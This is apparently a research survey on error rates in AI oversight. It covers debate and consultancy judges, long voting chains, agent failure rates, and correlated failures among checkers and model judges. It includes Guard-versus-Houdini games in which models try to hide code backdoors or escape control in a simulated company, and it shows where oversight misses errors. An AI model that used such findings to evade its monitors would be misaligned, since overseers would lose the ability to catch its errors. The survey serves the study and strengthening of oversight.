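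In 399 conversations about factual questions, participants who ended up with the right answer took 4.5 turns on average, while those who ended up wrong took 5.6. Accuracy was highest when participants asked the model nothing. This pattern doesn't prove that they relied on their own knowledge, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But it was absent from a second task about long stories that participants had no time to read, where they could seldom have known the answer themselves. Someone who relies on their own knowledge to catch the model's errors misses every error outside that knowledge, however high their overall accuracy.

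Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people recruited online answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time when asked directly. Participants who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Those who first read model-written arguments for both answers reached 73%, not significantly different from the model's score.

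Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) give counts in an extended version of the paper that separate misses from false alarms. The model's direct answer was wrong on one question per participant, and participants answered correctly in 72 of these 192 cases, a miss rate of 62.5%. They also went against about 18% of the model's correct answers. The 72 successes overstate how well people caught errors, because in 20 of them the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together from what it told them. In an exploratory analysis, seeing arguments for both sides improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

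The second experiment gave judges more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%.

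Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as support. Experts who reviewed the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggestions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to these simple forms of help, which did not include multi-round debates.

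### Judges of debates

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time. The 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, assessed claims about the disease in 448 sessions of each kind. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

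The overall error rate of 40% for consultancy again combines very different rates of misses and false alarms. Judges ended up accepting the adviser's position in 144 of the 230 sessions where it was wrong, a miss rate of 63%. They rejected it in 35 of the 218 sessions where it was right, a false-alarm rate of 16%. A budget that used 40% for both would allow too little for misses and far too much for false alarms.

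In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. About half the judges in each condition began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but consultancy produced no gain.

Keeping only the verdicts judges are confident in lowers the error rate, but many errors remain. Across the conditions in which people read debates, alone or before a group discussion, and then answered the question debated, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Among verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, 75.0% were right, but only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold. Rahman and colleagues also found that judges were overconfident, especially when their confidence was above 80%.

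### Whether judges err on the same questions

Pooling judges helps only if they tend to err on different questions. The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues is relevant here because all participants answered the same 48 questions. In a statistical model of the probabilities they gave to the correct answers, questions varied about three times as much as participants did, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on a log-odds scale.

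The spread of scores also suggests that judges' errors are correlated. If every question were equally hard, chance alone would give scores on 48 questions a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points, and differences in skill would widen it. In the group without research suggestions, the standard deviation was only 4 points. Scores cluster this tightly when most people get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. This spread implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between any two judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 1.7 independent judges. In the other group the standard deviation was 6 points, so the same calculation gives only a lower bound of about 0.1 on the correlation.

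GPT-4's answers are a likely common cause, since every participant saw them before doing any research. Showing judges the system's answer before they form their own view may therefore make a panel's judgments much less independent.

Style could also cause judges to make the same errors. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) were more satisfied with AI answers that had more depth and references, even when the quality was doubtful. They also disagreed with one another on finer points, so their errors were partly individual. A debater who learns to write long, fluent answers exploits only the shared part of these errors.

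The experiment by Carro and colleagues is weaker evidence about shared errors because each person judged only one debate. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Three independent judges who are each right 61.3% of the time would produce a correct majority 66.7% of the time. With this many judges, the shortfall is too small to show that their errors were correlated. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

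People and AI models may make a better combination. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested both on detecting synthetic legal evidence. Across 999 images, human correctness had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.34 with each model's, well below the correlations among the models. Even so, if a person and a model are each wrong on 10% of images, a correlation of 0.3 means both are wrong on 3.7%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

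### From experiments to a budget

The tree of 121 nodes allowed an error rate of 0.0083% per node, while judges in the debate experiments were wrong 30% to 42% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem for the protocols, which are meant to give judges small subquestions instead of whole disputes. Decomposition helps as long as the subquestions are easier to judge, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that experts will still disagree on some of them.

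*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested experts on something closer to a single step. Three clinicians voted on whether individual sentences in answers about surgery were correct. Their score implies that the majority was wrong on about 9% of 168 sentences, judged against labels from other experts. On medical questions chosen because they were difficult for AI models, a single clinician identified the specific error in only 34% of flawed solutions. Programmers identified the error in only 26% of arguments that reached the right verdict about a piece of code for the wrong reasons. In a debate, a judge who misses such reasoning may reward a debater for an invalid objection.

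Confirming a very low error rate takes a very large test. If judges answer m randomly chosen questions without a mistake, the 95% upper limit on their error rate is about 3/m. To show that the rate is below 0.0083%, judges would have to answer about 36,000 questions with known answers and make no errors. The result would apply only to questions from the same distribution. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters defended assigned statements, so the experiment measured average performance rather than performance on the worst claims a debater could find.

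Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking test questions with known answers from tasks that experts can judge easily but non-experts cannot, and from finished research that the AI system has not seen. A test on questions from actual debates would be more relevant, but overseers would have to repeat it as the debaters learn.

The proportion of errors in a test can also affect the measured miss rate. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, the model was wrong a quarter of the time, and participants knew it was sometimes wrong. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that an auditor who sees almost nothing but acceptable work may find it hard to stay attentive. Miss rates measured when errors are common could therefore underestimate how often judges miss the errors of a system that rarely fails. The agenda also calls for experiments on stability with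 human judges, and AISI knew of no earlier work on this.

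## Experiments with long chains of model calls

Researchers can rarely ask people the tens of thousands of questions needed to confirm a low error rate. Language models can answer millions, so researchers can see how errors accumulate over long chains of dependent steps and compare the results with the theory.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a language model solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The experiment allowed no wrong moves, so all the moves are in series. With an error rate of 0.1% per move, the chance of finishing without an error would be less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵.

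The system, MAKER, uses separate model calls for every move. Each call receives the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER collects answers until one is ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose the votes are independent, each is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

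1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Swapping right and wrong votes throughout any sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped sequence. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins.

If votes are right 99% of the time, raising the required lead, k, by one vote divides the error by 99. For a 95% chance of a run with no errors, k must be 3 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 6 for a billion. k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total cost grows in proportion to s log s.

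This only works if each call makes very few moves. A call that made 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, and voting would have to continue until several calls had produced the same correct sequence. By the paper's cost formula, the million-move puzzle would then cost more than 10,000 times as much as it does with one move per call.

Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on randomly chosen moves and picked GPT-4.1 mini because it was the cheapest commercial model for reaching a reliable solution. They set k = 3, which by the formula gives a 95% chance of success as long as no more than 0.36% of votes are wrong. The full run made no errors.

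One error-free run of this length puts the error rate after voting below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. If single votes are wrong 0.1% of the time, the formula gives an error rate of one in a billion. The run is consistent with that rate but far too short to confirm it.

### Errors that recur on the same move

The formula assumes that votes on the same move fail independently. To test this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. The test could have missed shared errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, the first run would contain about ten errors. If each had a one-in-four chance of recurring, there would be about a 6% chance that the second run repeated none of them.

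On the full puzzle, some votes shared errors. If every move had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones.

MAKER discards any answer that exceeds 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or has the wrong format, and asks again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Because such answers were rare, discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, and an overseer who looked only at that average would have seen little reason to add the filter. The main benefit was that fewer moves had both votes wrong.

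One move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. In samples of the two competing wrong answers, the model had read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and put disk 13 on top of disk 2. The two answers counted as different votes only because they recorded the new position differently. The right answer eventually won, but if the model had been more likely to give one of the wrong answers than the right one, further votes would have made the error more certain. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that one misleading phrasing doesn't affect every vote.

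### Why a single right answer helps

Under the given strategy, every position in the puzzle has exactly one right move, so all correct votes match. Christiano's example of 99 good answers and one bad one shows how voting can fail when correct answers can differ. When an overseer asks whether an experiment supports a conclusion, two sound answers may share almost no sentences. Another model could judge whether they are equivalent, but this would add a check with its own errors.

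The puzzle is favourable in other ways too. Its right answers are known in advance, so developers can measure the error rate before choosing k. Each call needs only the current position and the previous move, so none has to read a long history. The moves are much alike, and the measured error rate stayed nearly constant as the number of disks grew. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, whereas an overseer using amplification would have to decide how to divide the question.

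In a smaller experiment, the models divided the task themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication problem, and others voted on the proposals and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones, though multiplication problems still have a single right answer.

### Choosing between different answers

Software repair is closer to an overseer's situation, because many different patches can fix the same fault. Sunkaraneni and colleagues therefore have models compare candidate patches instead of counting identical ones. In their protocol, a single rejection by a critic removes a candidate, and the survivor that wins the most of the comparator's pairwise comparisons goes forward.

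The guarantee assumes coverage and identifiability. Coverage means that useful candidates appear with at least some fixed probability at every state the process can reach. Identifiability means that, at every such state, critics catch bad candidates with some fixed probability and the comparator prefers a useful candidate to a bad one more than half the time. Coverage does not imply identifiability. For example, if 99 of 100 actions are useful but nothing reveals which one is bad, most actions are useful, but drawing more proposals does not help identify the one to avoid.

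On SWE-bench Verified, a single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the 500 tasks. Using the protocol to choose among eight attempts raised this to 76.4%, while a perfect selector would have reached 79.0%. The protocol gained 47 of the 60 additional tasks that a perfect selector would have solved. Of the 118 tasks it still failed, 105 had no correct patch among the eight attempts, so better checking could have solved only 13 more.

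The gains varied with the subject. On hard school mathematics problems, selection raised accuracy from 48.8% to 71.2%, out of a possible 75.0%. On difficult formal proofs, selection raised it from 19.5% to 25.0%, out of a possible 32.3%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

On the software tasks, one comparator vote per pair gave 75.5%, three gave 76.2%, and more brought little further improvement. If the votes were independent and each was more likely than not to pick the correct patch in every pair, enough votes would raise the result to 79.0%. The early plateau suggests that the comparator makes systematic errors on some pairs.

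Giving the comparator access to the rest of the code helped where repetition could not. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested this with another model, Qwen3.6-27B, using the same candidate patches with and without the added access. The comparator's average accuracy on pairs rose from 54% to 59%, and the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. If these accuracies held for every pair and votes were independent, reducing the error on a pair to 0.1% would take up to about 2,200 votes at 54% accuracy and up to about 430 at 59%.

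These experiments mostly test a single choice between finished solutions. The theorem about chains requires the same advantage at every intermediate state, where a comparator may have to judge a half-finished repair without any tests to run. Sunkaraneni and colleagues acknowledge that their results provide little evidence about how such choices combine over many steps.

### When earlier errors cause later ones

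MAKER gives each call a clean, short prompt, whereas most AI agents work within a growing record of their own earlier output. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied how that record affects the error rate.

Their baseline is a model with constant step accuracy p that never corrects its mistakes. It completes H steps with probability pᴴ, so the longest task it can complete with probability s has about

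H = ln s / ln p

steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Small gains in accuracy can therefore greatly extend the chain.

To test this baseline, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free by turn 15. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

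A rising error rate could come from the length of the model's history or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen proportion of errors. When the history was entirely correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but the largest ones stayed nearly perfect. As the share of errors in the history grew, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for the largest models tested without reasoning. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

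Self-conditioning invalidates the constant-rate model but not the adaptive union bound, which depends only on error rates after correct histories. Greater length does affect that bound, because it raises the error rate even after correct histories.

Self-conditioning is more damaging when the result is supposed to tolerate some errors, as in the stable arguments that several debate protocols require. Suppose a chain has 100 steps, with a 1% error rate as long as every earlier step is correct, and the result still holds with up to five errors. If the rate stays at 1% throughout, more than five errors occur in about 0.05% of runs. If it jumps to 20% after the first mistake, more than five occur in about 53% of runs. The chance of at least one error is 63% in both cases.

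Among the remedies tested, majority voting brought only marginal gains. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped some of them at first, but the rechecks filled their context (the text a model can take into account) and sometimes contained errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. The model can do without the earlier turns here because the latest total contains everything the next step needs.

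Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues observed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain the result. They also reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, because it is often unclear whether a step was a mistake.

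### A half-life for AI agents

For longer and more varied work, researchers often know only whether an agent finished the task. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and recorded how long each task takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute the task would take a person.

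If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, the agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work with probability 50% completes two days' work with probability 25%. One would expect this pattern if tasks consisted of many subtasks in series and agents seldom recovered from a failure.

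The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times its half-life, the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, respectively, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise.

In 2026 Ord revised this view after Gus Hamilton analysed the data using a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. The chance of completing a task of length t is then exp(−(t/c)^κ), where c sets the time scale and κ the shape. A κ of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a κ below 1 gives a falling one. Hamilton estimated κ to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

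An agent whose failure rate falls over the course of a task will fail more often on short tasks than an agent with the same half-life and a constant failure rate. The table shows the longest tasks that an agent with a ten-hour half-life could complete at reliability levels above 50%.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91 minutes | 74 minutes | 26 minutes |
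| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 25 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

An error budget depends on the bottom rows, where the models disagree most. Developers would need many runs on short tasks to choose between the models, because success rates near 50% provide little information about rare failures.

### Why the curve cannot settle the matter

A curve of success rate against task length can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task, even if the curve is measured perfectly. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the rest, and that the failure rate is constant within every task. The agent completes 58% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one constant failure rate, the 58% figure would imply only 34% success on two-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to fall because most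 of the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, under a standard model in which tasks differ in difficulty, no curve of the kinds METR and Hamilton fitted can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether success rates vary among tasks of the same length. If every task of a given length has a 50% success rate, two runs both succeed 25% of the time. If half the tasks always succeed and the rest always fail, two runs both succeed 50% of the time. Zhao used this difference to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates decline. The estimates pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in one data release and for three of the five that could be tested in another.

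Repeated runs also tend to agree, which limits the value of voting on whole tasks. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

To estimate the failure rate within a task, Zhao also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this assumption in four preregistered experiments on chains of simple arithmetic, where each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. In the first experiment, the model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48.

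The other three experiments, on new sets of chains, gave the same result. One used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain was 96 steps long. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to account for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens, and for about half of it in gpt-oss-20b.

Extrapolating from error rates measured on short tasks can seriously underestimate failures in longer ones. In one of the experiments, Qwen3-8B runs that were correct through step 18 failed somewhere in steps 19 to 24 1.8% of the time if the chain ended at step 24, and 13.4% of the time if it continued to step 48. A budget based on the short chain would have allowed for about a seventh of the longer chain's failures on those six steps.

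The error rate also rose within a run. If it had stayed constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been the square of the chance for the first 24. On Qwen3-8B, the actual chance was 50 to 63 percentage points lower than that.

When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rates returned to those of a short chain. MAKER also starts afresh at every move, using its votes to establish the starting point for the next call. Zhao's experiments covered two small models and one kind of arithmetic, so the size of the effect in agents doing real work is unknown.

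### Overseers in a chain

The steps of a chain can also be stages of oversight. A trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and supervises an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed.

They treat each stage as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Both have Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The Guard's chance of winning is

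1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. A 400-point lead therefore means odds of ten to one. Engels and colleagues had many pairs of models play four games, and related each model's rating in each role to its general ability, as measured by a public ranking. They modelled this relation as a straight line that levels off when a model is too weak to play or cannot improve further.

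For a chain of several stages, the Guard's estimated chance of winning every stage is the product of its chances at each one. The table gives these estimates with the best number of stages, for a final Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Chance that every stage succeeds | Best number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find a secret opponent through group discussion | 13.5% | Rises with the gap |
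| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Rises with the gap |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Two for some gaps, one for large ones |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | Rises with the gap |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped Houdinis more than it helped Guards. Stronger Houdinis more often produced flaws that worked, though they were no better at hiding flaws from the Guard.

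More stages make each gap smaller but add chances to fail. The trade-off is easiest to see when both roles improve equally with general ability. Let a be the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of the same ability, g the total gap in ability, and n the number of stages. The Guard then leads by a − g/n points at every stage, and the chain succeeds with probability

(1 + 10^(−(a − g/n)/400))⁻ⁿ.

With a = 200 and g = 500, the chain succeeds 15.1% of the time with one stage, 18.4% with two, and 16.4% with three. Two stages work best, but the chain still usually fails.

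If the Guard's advantage is large, failures are rare and the union bound is nearly exact. The chance of failure is then about n × 10^(−(a − g/n)/400), which is smallest when n is about g/174, or one stage for every 174 points of the gap. For a gap of 400 points, this means two stages, and limiting the total failure probability to 1% requires a Guard advantage of about 1,120 points. With that advantage, the Guard would beat a Houdini of equal ability more than 600 times for each loss.

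Multiplying the stages' success probabilities assumes that the outcome of one stage does not affect the next. In the example with a = 200, each of the two stages succeeds 42.9% of the time, so the chain would succeed 18.4% of the time if the stages were independent. Depending on how their failures are related, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 42.9%. As the general limit for checks in series implies, even the worst dependence raises the failure probability only from 82% to 100%, but that increase eliminates any chance of success.

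The product also assumes that a model that loses to its Guard can serve as a loyal Guard at the next stage. Engels and colleagues ran only single-stage games, prompting each model to play one of the two roles. Catching a flaw in a model's code does not make that model trustworthy, so a Guard's win at one stage may not produce the Guard needed at the next. They acknowledge that dependence between stages could make errors compound or diminish. To measure this dependence, researchers would have to train a model under the first Guard's supervision and then test it as the second Guard.

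## Experiments on whether separately built checkers fail together

Dependence between checkers' failures matters far more when one checker is meant to catch what another misses than in a chain of Guards that must all win. Software engineers studied such dependence long before language models could write code. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the programs and takes the majority output. The argument for the method depended on separately written programs failing independently.

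### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have removed the same fault from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on one million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted reference program.

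The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

Some pairs did much worse than the total suggests. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs. An Irvine version failed on 936, including all 323 of those, so using it to check the Virginia version would have caught none of the failures. If the two had failed independently, they would most likely never have failed together in a million tests.

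About half of the faults affected more than one version, and the shared faults appeared in versions from both universities. For example, several students forgot one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the programmers had followed no disciplined process, that the versions had been tested too little, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment with six versions, identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the reliability of voting depends on how often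 versions fail on the same input, and that the critics had not tested whether those failures were independent. Different faults in unrelated parts of a program can cause failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs that rejected independence and had one of the critics on its team. Nobody had run a controlled comparison, so it remained unknown whether a stricter process would have removed the shared faults.

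The reply also reports that majority votes among three versions failed on 0.004% of inputs, about 18 times less often than single versions. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the figure would have been about 0.0001%. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate after voting by a factor of nearly 40.

### Why hard inputs are enough

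Checkers can fail together just because some inputs are harder than others, as in the earlier example of three monitors. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived how large this effect is for separately written programs. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that might be written which fail on input x. Two programs drawn independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

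P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction under independence, and the variance of the difficulty is the excess over it. A variance can't be negative, so under this model separate development never does better on average than independence predicts. It matches that prediction only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard.

Suppose 2% of inputs fool each checker half the time and the rest never do. Each checker then errs on 1% of inputs. If errors were independent, two checkers would err together on 0.01% of inputs, but here they do so on 2% × ½ × ½ = 0.5%, which is 50 times as often. The correlation between any two checkers' errors is about 0.5, so by the formula for the effective number of votes, even a very large panel is equivalent to only about two independent checkers.

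Majority voting does not reduce the error rate in this example. On a hard input, each vote is a coin flip, and a majority of any odd number of coin flips is wrong half the time. The panel therefore errs on 1% of inputs, the same as a single checker. Requiring every checker to accept still lowers the miss rate but causes more false alarms.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to forced diversity, in which different teams have to use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

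P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two fail together less often than independent checkers would.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose again that each method has trouble with 2% of inputs and fails on half of those. If the two hard sets don't overlap, the checkers never fail together. If they share a tenth of their hard inputs, the joint failure rate is 0.05%, five times the 0.01% expected under independence. To match the independent rate, they can share only one hard input in 50.

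Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate methods for certain systems that work as long as any one version works. For two-out-of-three voting, any simple rule they found depended on conditions that nobody could verify in practice.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded from the research up to then that diverse versions can be expected to improve reliability somewhat, but that the size of the gain was disputed and the assumption of independence was untenable. Dependence between checkers gets harder to measure as they improve. If two checkers each fail once in 10,000 cases, independent failures would coincide once in 100 million. Ruling out a joint failure rate ten times higher takes about 30 million tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software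 Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for the most demanding reliability targets.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million random tests, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

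The excess of 3.7 times is smaller than the tenfold excess of 1986, but the count behind it includes each input only once, however many programs fail on it. The published figures imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Most of the failing programs contained the same geometric mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest circle containing them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

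The effect is clearer when the programs vote. Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about 0.3 inputs. Any group with at least two of the 18 programs fails on all 419 inputs, and almost a third of the groups have at least two.

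A majority vote of all 48 programs would have made no errors in the million tests, because only 21 of them ever failed. An overseer who can run only three checkers gets little of the benefit of a larger panel.

Results from one specification may not be representative. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. For pairs of the remaining programs, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce, and on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, 72% did.

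Majority voting raised average reliability from 88% for one program to 90% for three and 91% for five. With independent failures, five programs would have reached roughly 95%. Voting achieved 43% of the gain expected under independence with three programs and 44% with five, so adding two programs did not close the gap.

Programs with different failure patterns sometimes had the same flaw. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 distinct patterns, but most of them relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on the grid's layout. An overseer who saw two such programs fail on different tests might wrongly conclude that their errors were unrelated.

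### When models choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests allow comparisons among far more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Collection of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
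| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face, a leaderboard for open models | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On questions like those in HELM, an overseer who treats disagreement between two models as an alarm would miss 60% of the cases in which both models are wrong.

Random choice is too low a baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 75% of all errors and the other two split the rest evenly, two models that choose independently will give the same answer on 59% of the questions they both get wrong. Tempting options could explain most of the HELM figure without any shared training.

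Kim and colleagues also examined what makes two models agree on wrong answers. Being from the same company raised the rate of agreement by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 8 on Hugging Face. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even across companies and architectures.

When one model grades another, the wrong answers they share lead to misses. In this study, the judge marked an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. If the judge is wrong on half of the questions the other model gets wrong, and both give the same answer in 60% of those cases, the judge accepts 30% of the model's wrong answers. Judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underestimated stronger ones.

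Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models with the same average accuracies, assuming their errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should agree 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 65% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42. A similarity of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

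In one experiment, nine models graded written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after controlling for the accuracy of the model being graded, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

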